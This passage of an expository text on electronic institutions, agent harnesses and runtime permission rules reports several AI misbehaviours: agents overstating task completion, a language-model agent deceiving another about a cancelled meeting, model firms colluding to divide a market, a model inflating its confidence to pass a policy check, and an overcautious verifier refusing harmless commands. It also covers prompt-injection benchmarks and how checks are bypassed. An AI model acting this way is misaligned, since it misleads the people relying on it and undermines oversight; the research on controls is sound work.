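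If Ana, a buyer, asks to leave the trade room while it is in state w1, where buyers cannot leave, her request stays pending until the scene reaches w2. The scene manager then briefly halts the scene and lets her out, unless her departure would leave fewer buyers than the specification requires. It handles requests to enter the same way, so no agent can join in the middle of an exchange that the designer wanted to keep closed.

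In the transition, Ana asks which scenes she can join and then sends `moveToScenes` with her choice. The transition manager refuses the request if the specification does not allow the move. Otherwise it holds the request until Ana can go on. At an "and" transition, she must wait for the other agents to arrive. If the settlement scene is already running, its scene manager admits her at the next state where buyers can enter. If her move calls for a new execution of the scene, the institution manager launches a scene manager for it. When she enters, her governor tells her the scene's current state and who else is there.

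d'Inverno and colleagues let a waiting agent add or withdraw target scenes, as long as the remaining ones are consistent with the type of transition. For example, a trader waiting for an auction could switch to private bargaining if the designer had connected both scenes to the same "or" transition.

Once Ana is in the settlement scene, she sends the payment message. The scene manager checks it like any other message, and after it succeeds, R2′ applies. The debt leaves Obl, and Ana's governor reports that she has fulfilled the obligation.

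### If the buyer does not pay

The two rules record Ana's debt but don't make her pay it. Esteva and colleagues' only condition for removing an agent from the institution is that it no longer takes part in any scene or transition, so an agent can leave with unmet obligations. A designer who wants to keep debtors inside has to build this into the scenes, for instance by giving buyers no exit from the settlement scene until they have paid.

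*A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) makes such restrictions explicit in a later design by the Barcelona group and a colleague in Aberdeen. Governors in this design write messages to a shared store, and a separate institutional agent applies rules to the state of the whole institution. A rule can therefore respond to events involving any number of agents, including the payment that the seller's governor in AMELI would miss.

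In their example, one agent offers a car for 1200, and a buyer with a credit of 3000 accepts. The institution's record then contains an obligation for the buyer to pay in the payment scene. Two constraints fix the amount by setting 1200 as both the minimum and the maximum. The record also prohibits the buyer, at a certain state of the payment scene, from asking the administrator for permission to leave. The protocol still has a message for leaving, but this buyer may not use it for now.

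The same design records attempts separately from valid messages. An agent can attempt to send anything, and each attempt is recorded with the label "att". The record gains a second entry, labelled "utt", only if the message is legal. The designer's rules determine whether an illegal attempt simply has no effect or also leads to a penalty. In AMELI, a failed message does not change Ω, but the monitoring tool that Arcos and colleagues describe shows inadmissible attempts to the people who run the institution.

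### What an agent can ask

Besides requests to act, AMELI's protocol includes five requests for information. An agent can ask its governor for:

- its pending obligations
- the transitions it can reach from its current scene
- the scenes it can join from its current transition
- the current state of a scene
- the agents taking part in a scene

The governor also notifies its agent, without being asked, of messages addressed to the agent, arrivals and departures, time-outs, the end of a scene, and obligations the agent has acquired or fulfilled. An agent could therefore work with very little memory of its own. For example, a buyer's program that lost its list of fish purchases could recover its debts from its governor, but not its reasons for buying.

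None of the listed requests lets an agent ask which messages are currently valid. An agent can learn that the trade room is in state w1, but it must know from the specification that w1 accepts demands, or try one to find out. Trying is safe if an invalid message merely fails, but if the message is valid, the agent may have bought a box of fish.

### Who can take part

An agent needs only a communication channel to its governor, which can be an ordinary network socket in the version Esteva and colleagues describe. AMELI does not depend on the agent's programming language or on how the agent makes decisions, so one buyer could be a few lines of code with a price limit and another an elaborate planner. People can also take part, and d'Inverno and colleagues mention a web interface for them.

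To trade successfully, an agent needs more than the channel. It must also form its requests correctly and use the institution's vocabulary. The Barcelona group's aBUILDER tool helps by reading a specification and generating the outline of an agent in Java. Arcos and colleagues explain that the generated code can navigate the scenes, but the agent's owner has to add the part that decides what to offer. Owners can also write the whole agent themselves.

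The agent still makes the decisions. According to d'Inverno and colleagues, it chooses which roles to play, when to join and leave, what to say to whom, and which scenes to visit. García-Camino and colleagues also have the governor keep to the protocol, while the outside agent must choose when the protocol allows several messages or prices.

A governor receives an agent's chosen action but not the reasons for it. BIGWire's request for zero units would be identical, and would produce the same failure message, whether it came from a programming error or from an owner testing the market's limits.

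## How does a governor differ from an agent's technical harness?

If someone built BIGWire today, a language model would probably choose its bids. A language model only produces text, so the developer would have to surround it with software, called a harness, that shows it the auction's messages, turns its answers into bids and calls it again when something happens. Most harnesses also refuse some of the actions that the model proposes, and these refusals can look just like a governor's, but the trader runs the harness and the market runs the governor.

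### What a harness contains

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for writing software. They define an agent as a model plus a harness, so the harness is everything in the agent except the model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) uses the same definition and calls the harness the "technical harness" to distinguish it from the working methods of a team of people and agents.

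"Everything except the model" doesn't settle which systems count. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions, all of which a system has to meet while the agent is working:

- It runs an agent loop, in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result.
- It has a tool interface through which the model can change something outside itself, such as a file, and not only read it.
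- It manages context, which means selecting what the model sees according to the task. Cutting off old messages when space runs out does not count.
- It has at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls counts. A log entry does not, because it changes nothing.

AMELI meets only two of these conditions. It has controls, and its messages let an agent observe and change the market. But it does not run a loop in which a model reasons or select what a model sees, so the agent has to provide both. A harness also needs only one agent, while an institution with a single participant would have little to regulate.

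Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components so that people can compare and audit harnesses. They cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. An agent that pays a company's suppliers could have all eight components, while AMELI covers only some of them:

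| Component | In an agent that pays suppliers | Counterpart in AMELI |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | takes invoices in order of due date, then stops | none; the agent plans for itself |
| Context and memory | shows the model the invoice and the supplier's earlier bills | reports on scenes and obligations, but no control over what the model sees |
| Tool and action interfaces | functions for reading invoices and sending payments | the language of messages |
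| Operational knowledge | a written instruction to check the tax number | none, unless the developer gives the agent the specification |
| Sandboxing | no access to files outside the accounts folder | managers that agents cannot reach; no limits on the agent's own machine |
| Permission model | reading is automatic, paying needs approval | arcs, constraints and norms |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | compares payments with invoices and keeps a log | the execution state and the monitoring tool |
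| Execution runtime and lifecycle | retries a failed connection, stops after an hour | time-outs for scenes, but not for the agent |

Gertler and colleagues distinguish operational knowledge from permissions because the model can ignore an instruction. Telling the agent in its prompt to get approval before paying is operational knowledge, while a payment function that will not run without approval is a permission. They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, since each can fail while the other works. For example, a sandbox may confine an agent to the accounts folder, but the agent can still delete every invoice there if its permissions don't prevent it.

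### One payment rule, written three ways

Suppose a company wants a second role, the controller, to approve every payment above 10,000 euros. Its paying agent has the role of clerk. The quickest solution is a check in the harness's own code:

```
def pay(payee, amount):
    if amount > 10_000 and not controller_approves(payee, amount):
        return "Refused: the controller has not approved this payment."
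    return bank.transfer(payee, amount)
```

This check is a real control by de Macedo's standard, because the model cannot get past an `if` statement by arguing. But it protects only the `pay` function. If the agent can also run commands and find the bank password, it can pay without calling `pay`. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) state the general requirement that every available path to the same effect must either go through the check or be closed. A governor's mediation depends on the same requirement.

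The company could instead write the rule in AgentSpec, a small language for run-time rules that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, some predicates to check and an enforcement. Their own example makes an agent ask its user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. Adapted to the company, it becomes:

```
rule @large_payment
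trigger
    Transfer
check
    amount_above(10000)
    !approved_by_controller
enforce
    stop
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, AgentSpec evaluates both predicates and applies the enforcement if both are true. The exclamation mark means "not". The enforcement `user_inspection` from the original example would be a mistake, since the user may be the person who ordered the payment. `stop` is safe, but it ends the agent's whole task, not only the payment. The other built-in options are to run a specified action, which could be a request to the controller, or to have the model reconsider.

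In tests with a simulated household robot, Wang and colleagues' rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the result shows that the enforcement works when a rule fits the danger. It is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody described.

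In an institution, the payment becomes a scene with three roles: clerk, controller and cashier. The cashier is a staff agent that instructs the bank once the scene reaches w3. In ISLANDER's notation, where an exclamation mark stands for a stored value, the arcs could be:

```
w0 → w1   request(?c:clerk, ?k:cashier, propose(?payee, ?amount))
w1 → w2   inform(?a:controller, !k:cashier, approve(!payee, !amount))
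w1 → w3   request(!c:clerk, !k:cashier, pay(!payee, !amount))   if !amount ≤ 10000
w2 → w3   request(!c:clerk, !k:cashier, pay(!payee, !amount))
```

A clerk who proposes 8,000 euros can pay at once. A clerk who proposes 12,000 and tries to pay while the scene is in w1 receives a failure message, because the constraint is false. Once the controller approves, the scene moves to w2 and the same request succeeds. The stored values tie the approval to one payee and one amount, so the clerk can't get 12,000 euros approved and then pay 20,000. The specification can also declare the clerk and controller roles incompatible, as the double auction does for trade managers and traders. That stops an agent from approving its own payment, but it doesn't stop one owner from registering two agents.

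### Where the rule is kept

To raise the limit to 15,000 euros, the company has to change the program in the first version, but only a number in the other two. Replacing the controller with a head of department is harder. In AgentSpec, the company has to rewrite the Python function `approved_by_controller`, while in the institution it edits the list of roles and one arc. But the institution also depends on code, because a cashier with a bug could pay the wrong supplier even after a correct exchange of messages.

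Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), keeps its rules entirely as data. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. For example, a rule may let an agent send chat messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent an explanation.

Such a rule could allow payments of up to 10,000 euros, but a larger payment would need a change of policy. In Progent, a language model proposes new rules as the task unfolds, and a solver, a program that reasons about logical constraints, checks whether they would allow anything that the old rules blocked. If they would, an approver has to accept them first; otherwise Progent applies them automatically. The company could make the controller the approver. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, Progent cut the share of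 successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

Progent's policy can change after every step, which is useful for one user with one task. Such frequent changes would be a nuisance in a market, because traders plan around the rules and need them to stay the same until someone with the authority to amend them does so.

### What the check can take into account

None of the three versions above would detect a clerk splitting 12,000 euros into two payments of 6,000. A programmer could extend any of them, but only as far as the records available to the check allow. AgentSpec gives its predicates the user's instruction and the agent's trajectory, meaning its states and actions so far. A predicate could therefore add up one agent's payments, but it would miss the other half if a second clerk's agent paid it. AMELI's stored values belong to one execution of a scene,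 so the total would restart from zero in a new execution. In the later design by García-Camino and colleagues, rules apply to the state of the whole institution, so a rule could add up all clerks' payments.

A technical harness can also keep shared records. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes one built on a Petri net, a model in which an action can happen only if certain places hold enough marks. Approvals and budgets are marks that actions use up. If a payment uses up the controller's approval, the clerk can't use that approval again. Two agents that draw on one budget can't both spend the last 6,000 euros. The net also records which agent performs each action.

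The check depends on roles because an approval counts only if the right party gives it. In the payment scene, only the controller has the power to approve, so an `approve` from a clerk has no effect.

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when nobody has assigned such powers. They had language-model agents schedule meetings for professors and students. In one experiment, an agent falsely told another that its appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the deception worked every time, and some agents acted on the claim despite noticing that it was unverified. In another experiment, a single agent kept making excuses and often prevented the group from meeting that week, because the task did not specify how many people were enough for a meeting or who could postpone it. An institution could have specified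 in advance who may cancel or postpone.

Suppose the clerk must also file a receipt within a day of each large payment. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used policy languages such as Rego and Cedar have no construct for such duties, so a policy writer has to add a separate rule that checks later whether the required act took place. The paper's system, AgenticRei, can attach a duty to a permission. For example, it can permit an agent to install software but require it to notify the head of security afterwards, and raise an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. AgenticRei can also waive a duty in specified circumstances and rank one rule above another.

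AgenticRei applies the same engine to tool calls and to messages between agents, which brings it close to a governor. However, its policy store holds lasting rules and not the state of each session, so a designer who wanted to allow `pay` only after `approve` would have to supply the fact that approval had happened from elsewhere. The prototype also only simulates the credential check that approval by a second role would depend on.

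### Whose agents the rule covers

Gertler and colleagues describe the harness as a layer that a single agent carries with it. They contrast it with agent infrastructure, the external systems through which agents deal with institutions and one another. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu similarly distinguishes the harness from the environment in which the agent acts. On either account, a fish market and its governors are outside BIGWire's harness.

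An institution is also separate from the agents in it. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) represents an institution as a typed record, a structured list that includes the positions, who holds them and when, and the rights attached to them. The record excludes the agents' abilities, beliefs and goals. Two markets with the same rules for messages are different institutions if they assign ownership or duties differently. *Institutional AI* also makes separation from the agents a design principle, which it calls agent-agnosticism.

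This matters most to whoever would bear the loss. Gertler and colleagues list the parts of a harness such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that may change, subject to the authority of the user or an administrator. These parts include the permission rules, the sandbox setting and the model itself. One documented mode bypasses permissions altogether. That may be reasonable when users risk their own files, but a seller of fish cannot rely on a credit limit that the buyer can switch off.

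The seller may not be able to read the buyer's limit either, because vendors may treat a harness's design as proprietary, as Gertler and colleagues note. A market, by contrast, has to publish at least enough of its specification for outsiders to build agents that work there.

### The case for calling a governor part of a harness

The literature of 2026 gives good grounds for rejecting the distinction between a governor and a harness. De Macedo makes control one of the four defining conditions of a harness and treats guardrails, the mechanisms that block or limit actions, as parts of it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists a "verification and governance layer" among six components. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) defines a harness as a system that coordinates one or more components driven by language models. Its account of a harness is close to a description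 of an institution, since the parts include a policy on who may use which tools, a policy on what information agents may share, and a protocol for delegating tasks and confirming actions.

Harnesses do not need their rules in code either. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight harnesses twice, three months apart, and found that rules of behaviour were moving from prompts into configuration. Liu describes hooks, usually short commands that run before or after an action, as the main way institutional policy attaches to a harness in practice. A company can use them to require approval by two people without changing the core of the harness.

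*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a "policy-governed" harness that shows how far this can go. Each rule tests the tool's name, the arguments and the current state, then allows the call, denies it or requires confirmation. Agentao first rejects calls that are unsafe under any policy. It then applies the restrictions for the current run, the host application's rules and finally the defaults of the chosen mode. For the payment, the company would add a host rule that requires confirmation above 10,000 euros, and the host would send the confirmation request to the controller. Agentao records the decision and tells the model if a call is refused. Tool calls by agents that the main agent creates go through the same check.

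SpecHarness, the system by Li and colleagues, comes closer still. It turns the written instructions for a task into obligations, each linked to its source, and keeps a ledger of which ones the agent has met. The agent can propose an action or ask to finish, but only evidence from an approved checker can change the ledger. The researchers keep the ledger out of the agent's control because agents overstate what they have finished. On 87 tasks, agents driven by seven language models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the instructions, but their claimed completion rate was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points above their actual one. A paying agent's statement that the controller has approved should therefore not count as an approval. SpecHarness is a harness by name and design, and it has a specification, pending obligations and a state that the agent cannot edit.

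This argument succeeds for a company that runs all its own agents. The company writes the payment rule, owns both the clerk's agent and the controller's, and loses the money if the check fails. Agentao with a good policy file could do a governor's job there, and the name would matter little. Harnesses and governors differ only in degree in how they store rules, how much history they consult and whether they track duties, and some harnesses now do better on these points than AMELI did.

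The argument is weaker when the agents belong to parties with competing interests. SpecHarness's ledger covers one agent's task. *Where Reliability Lives* describes a standing institution that judges acts, keeps a lasting history of what has been accepted, and provides guarantees that last beyond any single task. A buyer's unpaid debt has to stay on record after the buyer's session ends, and the seller has to be able to rely on that record. A harness can keep such a record only if the other parties trust whoever runs it, and it is then doing the market's job.

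Agentao's policies also depend on where their facts come from. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent may send a reply to a customer if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number as an argument, so a reply can be sent because the model overstated its confidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, modelled on prescriptions for controlled drugs, in which a distinct outside authority must attest each precondition of an action. The controller's approval would then have to come from the controller's own system.

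Some systems fall between a harness and a governor even in who runs the check. An employer, for example, can lock the settings of its employees' harnesses. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent have a personal harness for dealing with its owner and a social harness for dealing with other agents. The social harness signs messages, keeps them in order and compares them with shared norms, and its top layer connects to common institutions that investigate and punish. A governor would stop a faulty agent's invalid message on the way out. Under this proposal the agent may still send the message, but an honest recipient's harness can reject it. The researchers leave the boundary between the two harnesses open.

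A trader can have both kinds of check, in which case a bid has to pass both. BIGWire's harness might refuse any bid above 5,000 euros because its owner doesn't want to risk more, and the market's governor might refuse a bid of 3,000 euros because BIGWire has only 2,000 in credit.

### Tests to apply to a system

A product's name is a poor guide to where it falls, so it is better to try three things.

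One test is whether a rule can be changed without changing code. Changing who must approve an action is a better trial than changing an amount, since many systems store numbers as settings. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) swapped one governance specification for another in its experiments without changing the runtime code or the models, so its system passes. But part of each specification was a file of instructions that the model could disregard, so the trial should also include an agent that attempts what the new rule forbids.

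AMELI, Progent and AgentSpec differ in what they need to admit an agent from another developer. AMELI needs only a connection and a shared vocabulary. Progent can sit between any agent and its tools without changes to the agent, but its policy is designed for one user's task. AgentSpec has to hook into the software that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues built it for LangChain, a popular library for making agents, and someone would have to adapt it for an agent made another way. If the new agent's developer has to install the check, the other participants also need a way to know that it is still there.

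One way to compare a governor with a harness is to look for the rule behind a refusal. Suppose someone requests 12,000 euros without approval and is refused. A check coded into the harness returns whatever message the programmer wrote, which may no longer match the condition in the code. AgenticRei logs the rule that applied and a fingerprint of the policy in force, so an auditor can find the right version of the policy months later. The log records the names of attributes but not their values, so it would not contain the 12,000.

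A governor refuses some messages, such as a clerk's `approve`, because no arc allows them rather than because a rule forbids them. The most informative answer would then list the messages valid at that point and the roles that can send them. It also matters who receives the answer, because an explanation in the operator's log does not help an outside trader whose bid failed unless the market lets the trader ask for it.

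## Should a governor block a forbidden act or penalise it afterwards?

AMELI's governors refuse every message that breaks the protocol, whereas FM96.5 let some forbidden bids through and fined the bidder. Blocking is better when the governor can tell from the act itself that it breaks a norm and nobody could have a good reason to do it, such as a bid from an agent that isn't a buyer. But often a governor can't tell in time, or the norm has exceptions that its designer didn't foresee. It is then better to let the agent act and penalise it later.

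### Jones and Sergot's distinction

*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot with first drawing the distinction between blocking a forbidden act and penalising it afterwards for computer systems of this kind. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) traces the term "regimentation" to a chapter on law and computer systems that Jones and Sergot published in 1993.

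The idea behind it appears in Jones and Sergot's *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995, revised from a 1992 paper). Their main example is the library regulations at Imperial College. They argue that designers need some form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as soon as they have to distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is the case.

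A library can program its loan desk to refuse an eleventh book to a borrower whose limit is ten, so it never needs to record a borrower with eleven books. But it can't stop a borrower from keeping a book past the due date, so its records need a way to describe an overdue loan and its consequences.

Noriega and colleagues base the choice between blocking and penalising on what the computer system itself controls. A bank can prevent an account from being overdrawn, because the balance is an entry in its own records, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

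### What blocking guarantees

Blocking works whatever the agent wants, and a refused bid fails in the same way for a ten-line script as for a language model. A sanction works only if the agent or its owner would rather avoid it. Grossi and colleagues point out that the designer of an open system can't assume this, because different developers program the agents. A ban deters an agent that still needs the market, but not one that has already bought its fish. Probation works on people partly because they take it as a warning, which most programs would not.

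Blocking also prevents harm that a penalty can't undo. If a clerk's agent sends 12,000 euros to a fraudster, a fine on the clerk does not bring the money back.

Making forbidden acts impossible has a drawback, which Grossi and colleagues explain with three versions of chess. On a computer board, a player can't move a rook like a bishop. Grossi and colleagues put AMELI's governors in this category. If an automatic referee watches the board instead, players can make illegal moves but are always penalised. With a human referee, illegal moves may also go unpunished. The computer board gives the most protection, but its designer has to know every possible move in every situation beforehand.

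Making violations impossible can also burden everyone who complies. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that wants to rule out delivering damaged parcels. Its couriers could wait at the door until each addressee opens the parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. No damaged parcel would then count as delivered, but every delivery would take longer and every addressee would have to be at home.

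Some of the people who developed governors came to share this concern. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007), which Noriega and Sierra co-wrote, says that existing systems mostly constrain agents' behaviour and so severely limit their autonomy.

### Blocking a command is not the same as preventing a result

A governor in a fish market can block a forbidden bid, because a bid exists only if the institution accepts it. In a building, a governor can refuse a command to the cooling system, but a room can get hot whether or not the institution allows it.

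*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* gives an invented example set on a summer afternoon in an office building. The electricity grid offers to pay for lower consumption, and the operator's agent proposes to let the chilled water warm by three degrees. No occupied room may exceed 28 °C. A model of the building predicts a peak of 27.5 °C with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees, so the true peak could be 28.7 °C, and the verifier refuses the command. The agent then proposes a rise of two degrees with some cooling beforehand. The predicted peak is now 26.7 °C, or 27.9 °C with the margin, so the verifier accepts the command.

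The refused command is certain not to run, but the model's declared confidence that the rooms will stay below 28 °C is only 95% in the example. A heat wave or a broken sensor could still push the temperature over the limit.

Refusals also leave less evidence than permissions. Thermometer readings reveal when the verifier has wrongly allowed a command, but nobody can measure how warm the rooms would have become under a command it refused, so an overcautious verifier could go on refusing harmless commands for years. The paper's remedy is to rerun the refused plan on a more accurate model, using the weather and occupancy that actually occurred. This problem is smaller in an auction, where anyone can compare a refused bid with the published rule.

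### What penalties can handle

Some norms require judgement to check. *Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum) gives the example of a police register whose administrator must correct incorrect data. The system can't tell whether an entry is incorrect without other sources of information, so the designer has to delegate the check to someone who has them. A program can check other norms, but too slowly to do so every time. The institution can instead verify compliance overnight, once a week or at random, as airports do with passengers. If a check finishes only after the act, the governor can't use it to block the act, but the institution can still impose a penalty.

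Penalties also leave room for justified exceptions. Suppose the auctioneer wants to withdraw a box before the price reaches the reserve because the fish is spoiled. A governor that blocked early withdrawals would keep the spoiled fish on sale. If the norm carries a fine instead, the auctioneer can withdraw the box at once, explain why, and ask the market to waive the fine. The designer could write an exception for spoiled fish into the rule, but would have to anticipate the problem.

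An auctioneer can also use this freedom to break a norm for a bad reason. Grossi and colleagues note that an agent that can reason about norms treats a fine as one more cost and breaks the norm whenever the gain exceeds the fine. But they also point out that an institution can give agents a reputation for compliance only if agents are able to break the rules. Under full blocking, every agent has a clean record, so a prospective partner learns nothing from it.

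A third group of norms can be broken only by a pattern of acts, so there is no single act that a governor should block. Collusion between firms is one such pattern, and the experiment described below tests penalties against it.

Penalties require further norms. In an example that Grossi and colleagues base on Spanish rules for organ transplants, one norm forbids the use of racial data in allocating organs, another tells inspectors to make random checks every two months, and another requires a fine for a hospital that breaks the first. They define the general process as

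Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Here S is the set of norms, and Regiment(S) contains those whose violation the institution blocks. Enforce takes the remaining norms and adds norms about checking for violations and reacting to them. Since an inspector can skip a check, the added norms may need enforcement too, which adds more norms, and so on. Human institutions stop at some final body, such as a supreme court, whose errors nobody punishes. An electronic institution can stop after one step, because its designer programs the inspectors and can make checks and penalties automatic.

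### Why a governor cannot block an obligation into being

A governor can enforce a prohibition just by ignoring the agent's message. An obligation requires the agent to send a message, so if the agent stays silent, the governor has nothing to refuse. The institution also cannot add an obligatory action to the agent's intentions, as Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues point out.

In the earlier example, Ana owes 18 euros for lot 7. Her governor can refuse everything else she tries until she pays. In effect, the designer has replaced the duty to pay with a prohibition on leaving the settlement scene before she pays, which a governor can enforce. But Ana can stay in the scene without paying, and she will if her program has crashed. Blocking her other actions puts pressure on her only if she wants to take them, so it works through her preferences, as a fine does.

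The institution can also pay on Ana's behalf. Grossi and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. An agent can leave a deposit on entry or sign a contract that lets the institution pay the agent's bills. The seller then gets the 18 euros even if Ana never decides to pay. For the seller this may be as good as blocking, provided the deposit is large enough. But the method covers only acts that the institution can perform itself, such as moving money between accounts it controls. The institution can't deliver the seller's fish or reveal a defect that only the seller knows about.

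If neither method is enough, the institution has to define what counts as a violation and what happens next. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose giving each norm a condition for detecting its violation, a sanction, and a list of repairs that return the system to an acceptable state. In their example, a hospital's allocator may not assign an organ to a patient before checking that they are compatible. An alarm goes off when an unchecked assignment starts. As a sanction, the system informs the board. To repair the violation, it stops the assignment, records the incident, and lets the assignment resume only after the allocator has done the check.

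### Choosing a method for each norm

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* uses both methods in its building example. The verifier blocks commands that threaten the heat limit, the cooling equipment or the cap on peak power, because the harm is immediate and falls on people who can't renegotiate, and the verifier can check for it within seconds. The paper leaves the building's carbon budget to a later audit of meter readings, because one afternoon adds little carbon and the forecasts are uncertain. Persistent overuse damages the agent's reputation and can lead to its exclusion.

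The same considerations give these results for norms from the earlier examples:

| Norm | Method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only buyers may bid | block | the governor knows the agent's role before the bid takes effect |
| Payments above 10,000 euros need approval | block | the company may never recover the money |
| The auctioneer may not withdraw a box early | penalise | the fish may be spoiled |
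| A winner must pay | take a deposit, and penalise any shortfall | the governor can't make the winner choose to pay |
| Firms may not divide a market between them | penalise | the pattern appears only over several rounds |

### A governance graph for a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a penalty-based institution for the last of these norms. In their simulated market, two firms run by language models decide each round how much to make of two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper to make is different for each firm.

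The firms can compete in both products or divide the market, so that each makes only its cheap product and sells it at a monopoly price. They don't need to exchange messages to divide it, since each sees what the other produced in earlier rounds. A firm that makes 60 units of one product and none of the other has submitted a valid decision, and it may only be experimenting. Only the history of both firms shows whether the division lasts.

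The companion paper of the same name, *Institutional AI*, gives another reason to rely on incentives. It argues that training and prompts can't guarantee what a capable model will pursue, so designers should change the payoffs until compliance is the agent's best choice.

The institution's norms follow a scheme called ABDICO. It extends a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995, and the letters stand for attribute, object, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". The central norm reads roughly as follows:

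```
Attribute   firm i
Deontic     is obliged
Aim         to choose quantities independently
Object      in its production decision
Condition   when the Oracle detects evidence of collusion in public market data
Or else     Active → Warning
```

The institution can't observe whether a firm chose independently, so it treats statistical evidence of collusion as the violation. Two firms that specialised independently could therefore also break the norm.

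"Active" and "Warning" are states in a governance graph, which lists every state a firm can be in and every allowed transition between them. The graph is part of a file called the manifest, which the institution publishes before the firms make their first decision. The manifest also contains the rules for selecting a transition, the fine amounts, the timing, and the format of notices to firms. A digital fingerprint identifies the exact version of the manifest, and a log that allows only additions links every penalty to that version.

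Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for evidence using fixed thresholds, not a language model. It flags firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay unusually close for several rounds, products whose output comes mostly from one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product. If it opens a case, the manifest's rules determine the transition, and the request goes to the Controller. The Controller carries out the transition only if the manifest declares it, the firm is in the right state, and any waiting period is over.

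| State | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | |
| Warning | a public notice, with no cost | expires after a set time |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least 200 dollars | a clean record, or credits by way of a short-lived state called Credited |
| Suspended | no production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | expires after a set time |

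A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks healthier, and can hold up to three. Spending a credit lowers the firm's fine by one level. The institution grants no relief while one firm's share of a product is too large.

Nothing in this design intercepts a firm's proposal. The Oracle reads past market results, and a firm that triggers a case still sells what it made. The institution does block a suspended firm from producing, and it blocks the Controller from imposing a penalty that isn't in the manifest. The second restriction matches Grossi and colleagues' advice to leave the norm itself breakable but make its enforcement automatic.

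### How large does the penalty have to be?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which collusion does not pay:

pS ≥ Δπ

Δπ, the rent from collusion, is the expected profit per round under market division minus that under competition. The variable p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty within the monitoring window. S is the firm's expected loss from fines and suspension if it is penalised, with later losses discounted.

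Suppose collusion brings in an extra 100 dollars per round and p is 0.4. The penalty S must be at least 100 / 0.4 = 250 dollars. This holds only if the window is one round long, because the condition uses the rent per round but the probability per window. If 0.4 is the chance of a penalty within five rounds, the firm gains 500 dollars over those rounds, and S must be at least 500 / 0.4 = 1,250 dollars. A designer who overlooked the difference would set the penalty at a fifth of the necessary amount.

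The condition also leaves out penalties on innocent firms. If a firm that does not collude still faces a penalty with probability 0.1, colluding raises the risk only from 0.1 to 0.4. The one-round penalty then has to be 100 / 0.3, or about 333 dollars.

We can estimate the rent in the experiment from the market's price formula and costs. Each firm earns about 1,444 dollars per round if both compete as standard theory predicts, and 1,800 if they divide the market completely, so the rent from dividing it is about 356. A 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800 dollars. Leaving aside warnings, credits and suspensions, this fine makes division unprofitable if it is imposed in at least 56% of rounds. The threshold drops to 26% of rounds for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine. Escalating fines can therefore deter firms that the institution catches less often.

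If a fine takes 100% of a firm's profit for a round, the firm keeps nothing whatever it produces, so the fine alone gives it no reason to stop colluding. The incentive has to come from the chance to escape later fines, so the rules for reducing penalties matter as much as the rules for escalating them.

The condition assumes that agents compare payoffs. This holds in the experiment because each firm's prompt told it to maximise long-run profit. It would not hold for an agent that valued something the institution can't take away.

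### The Cournot experiment

In a Cournot market, firms choose the quantities they supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their Cournot market on a study by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms divided the market without being told to collude.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the ungoverned condition, the firms were told only to maximise profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricted output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, the firms were subject to the governance graph.

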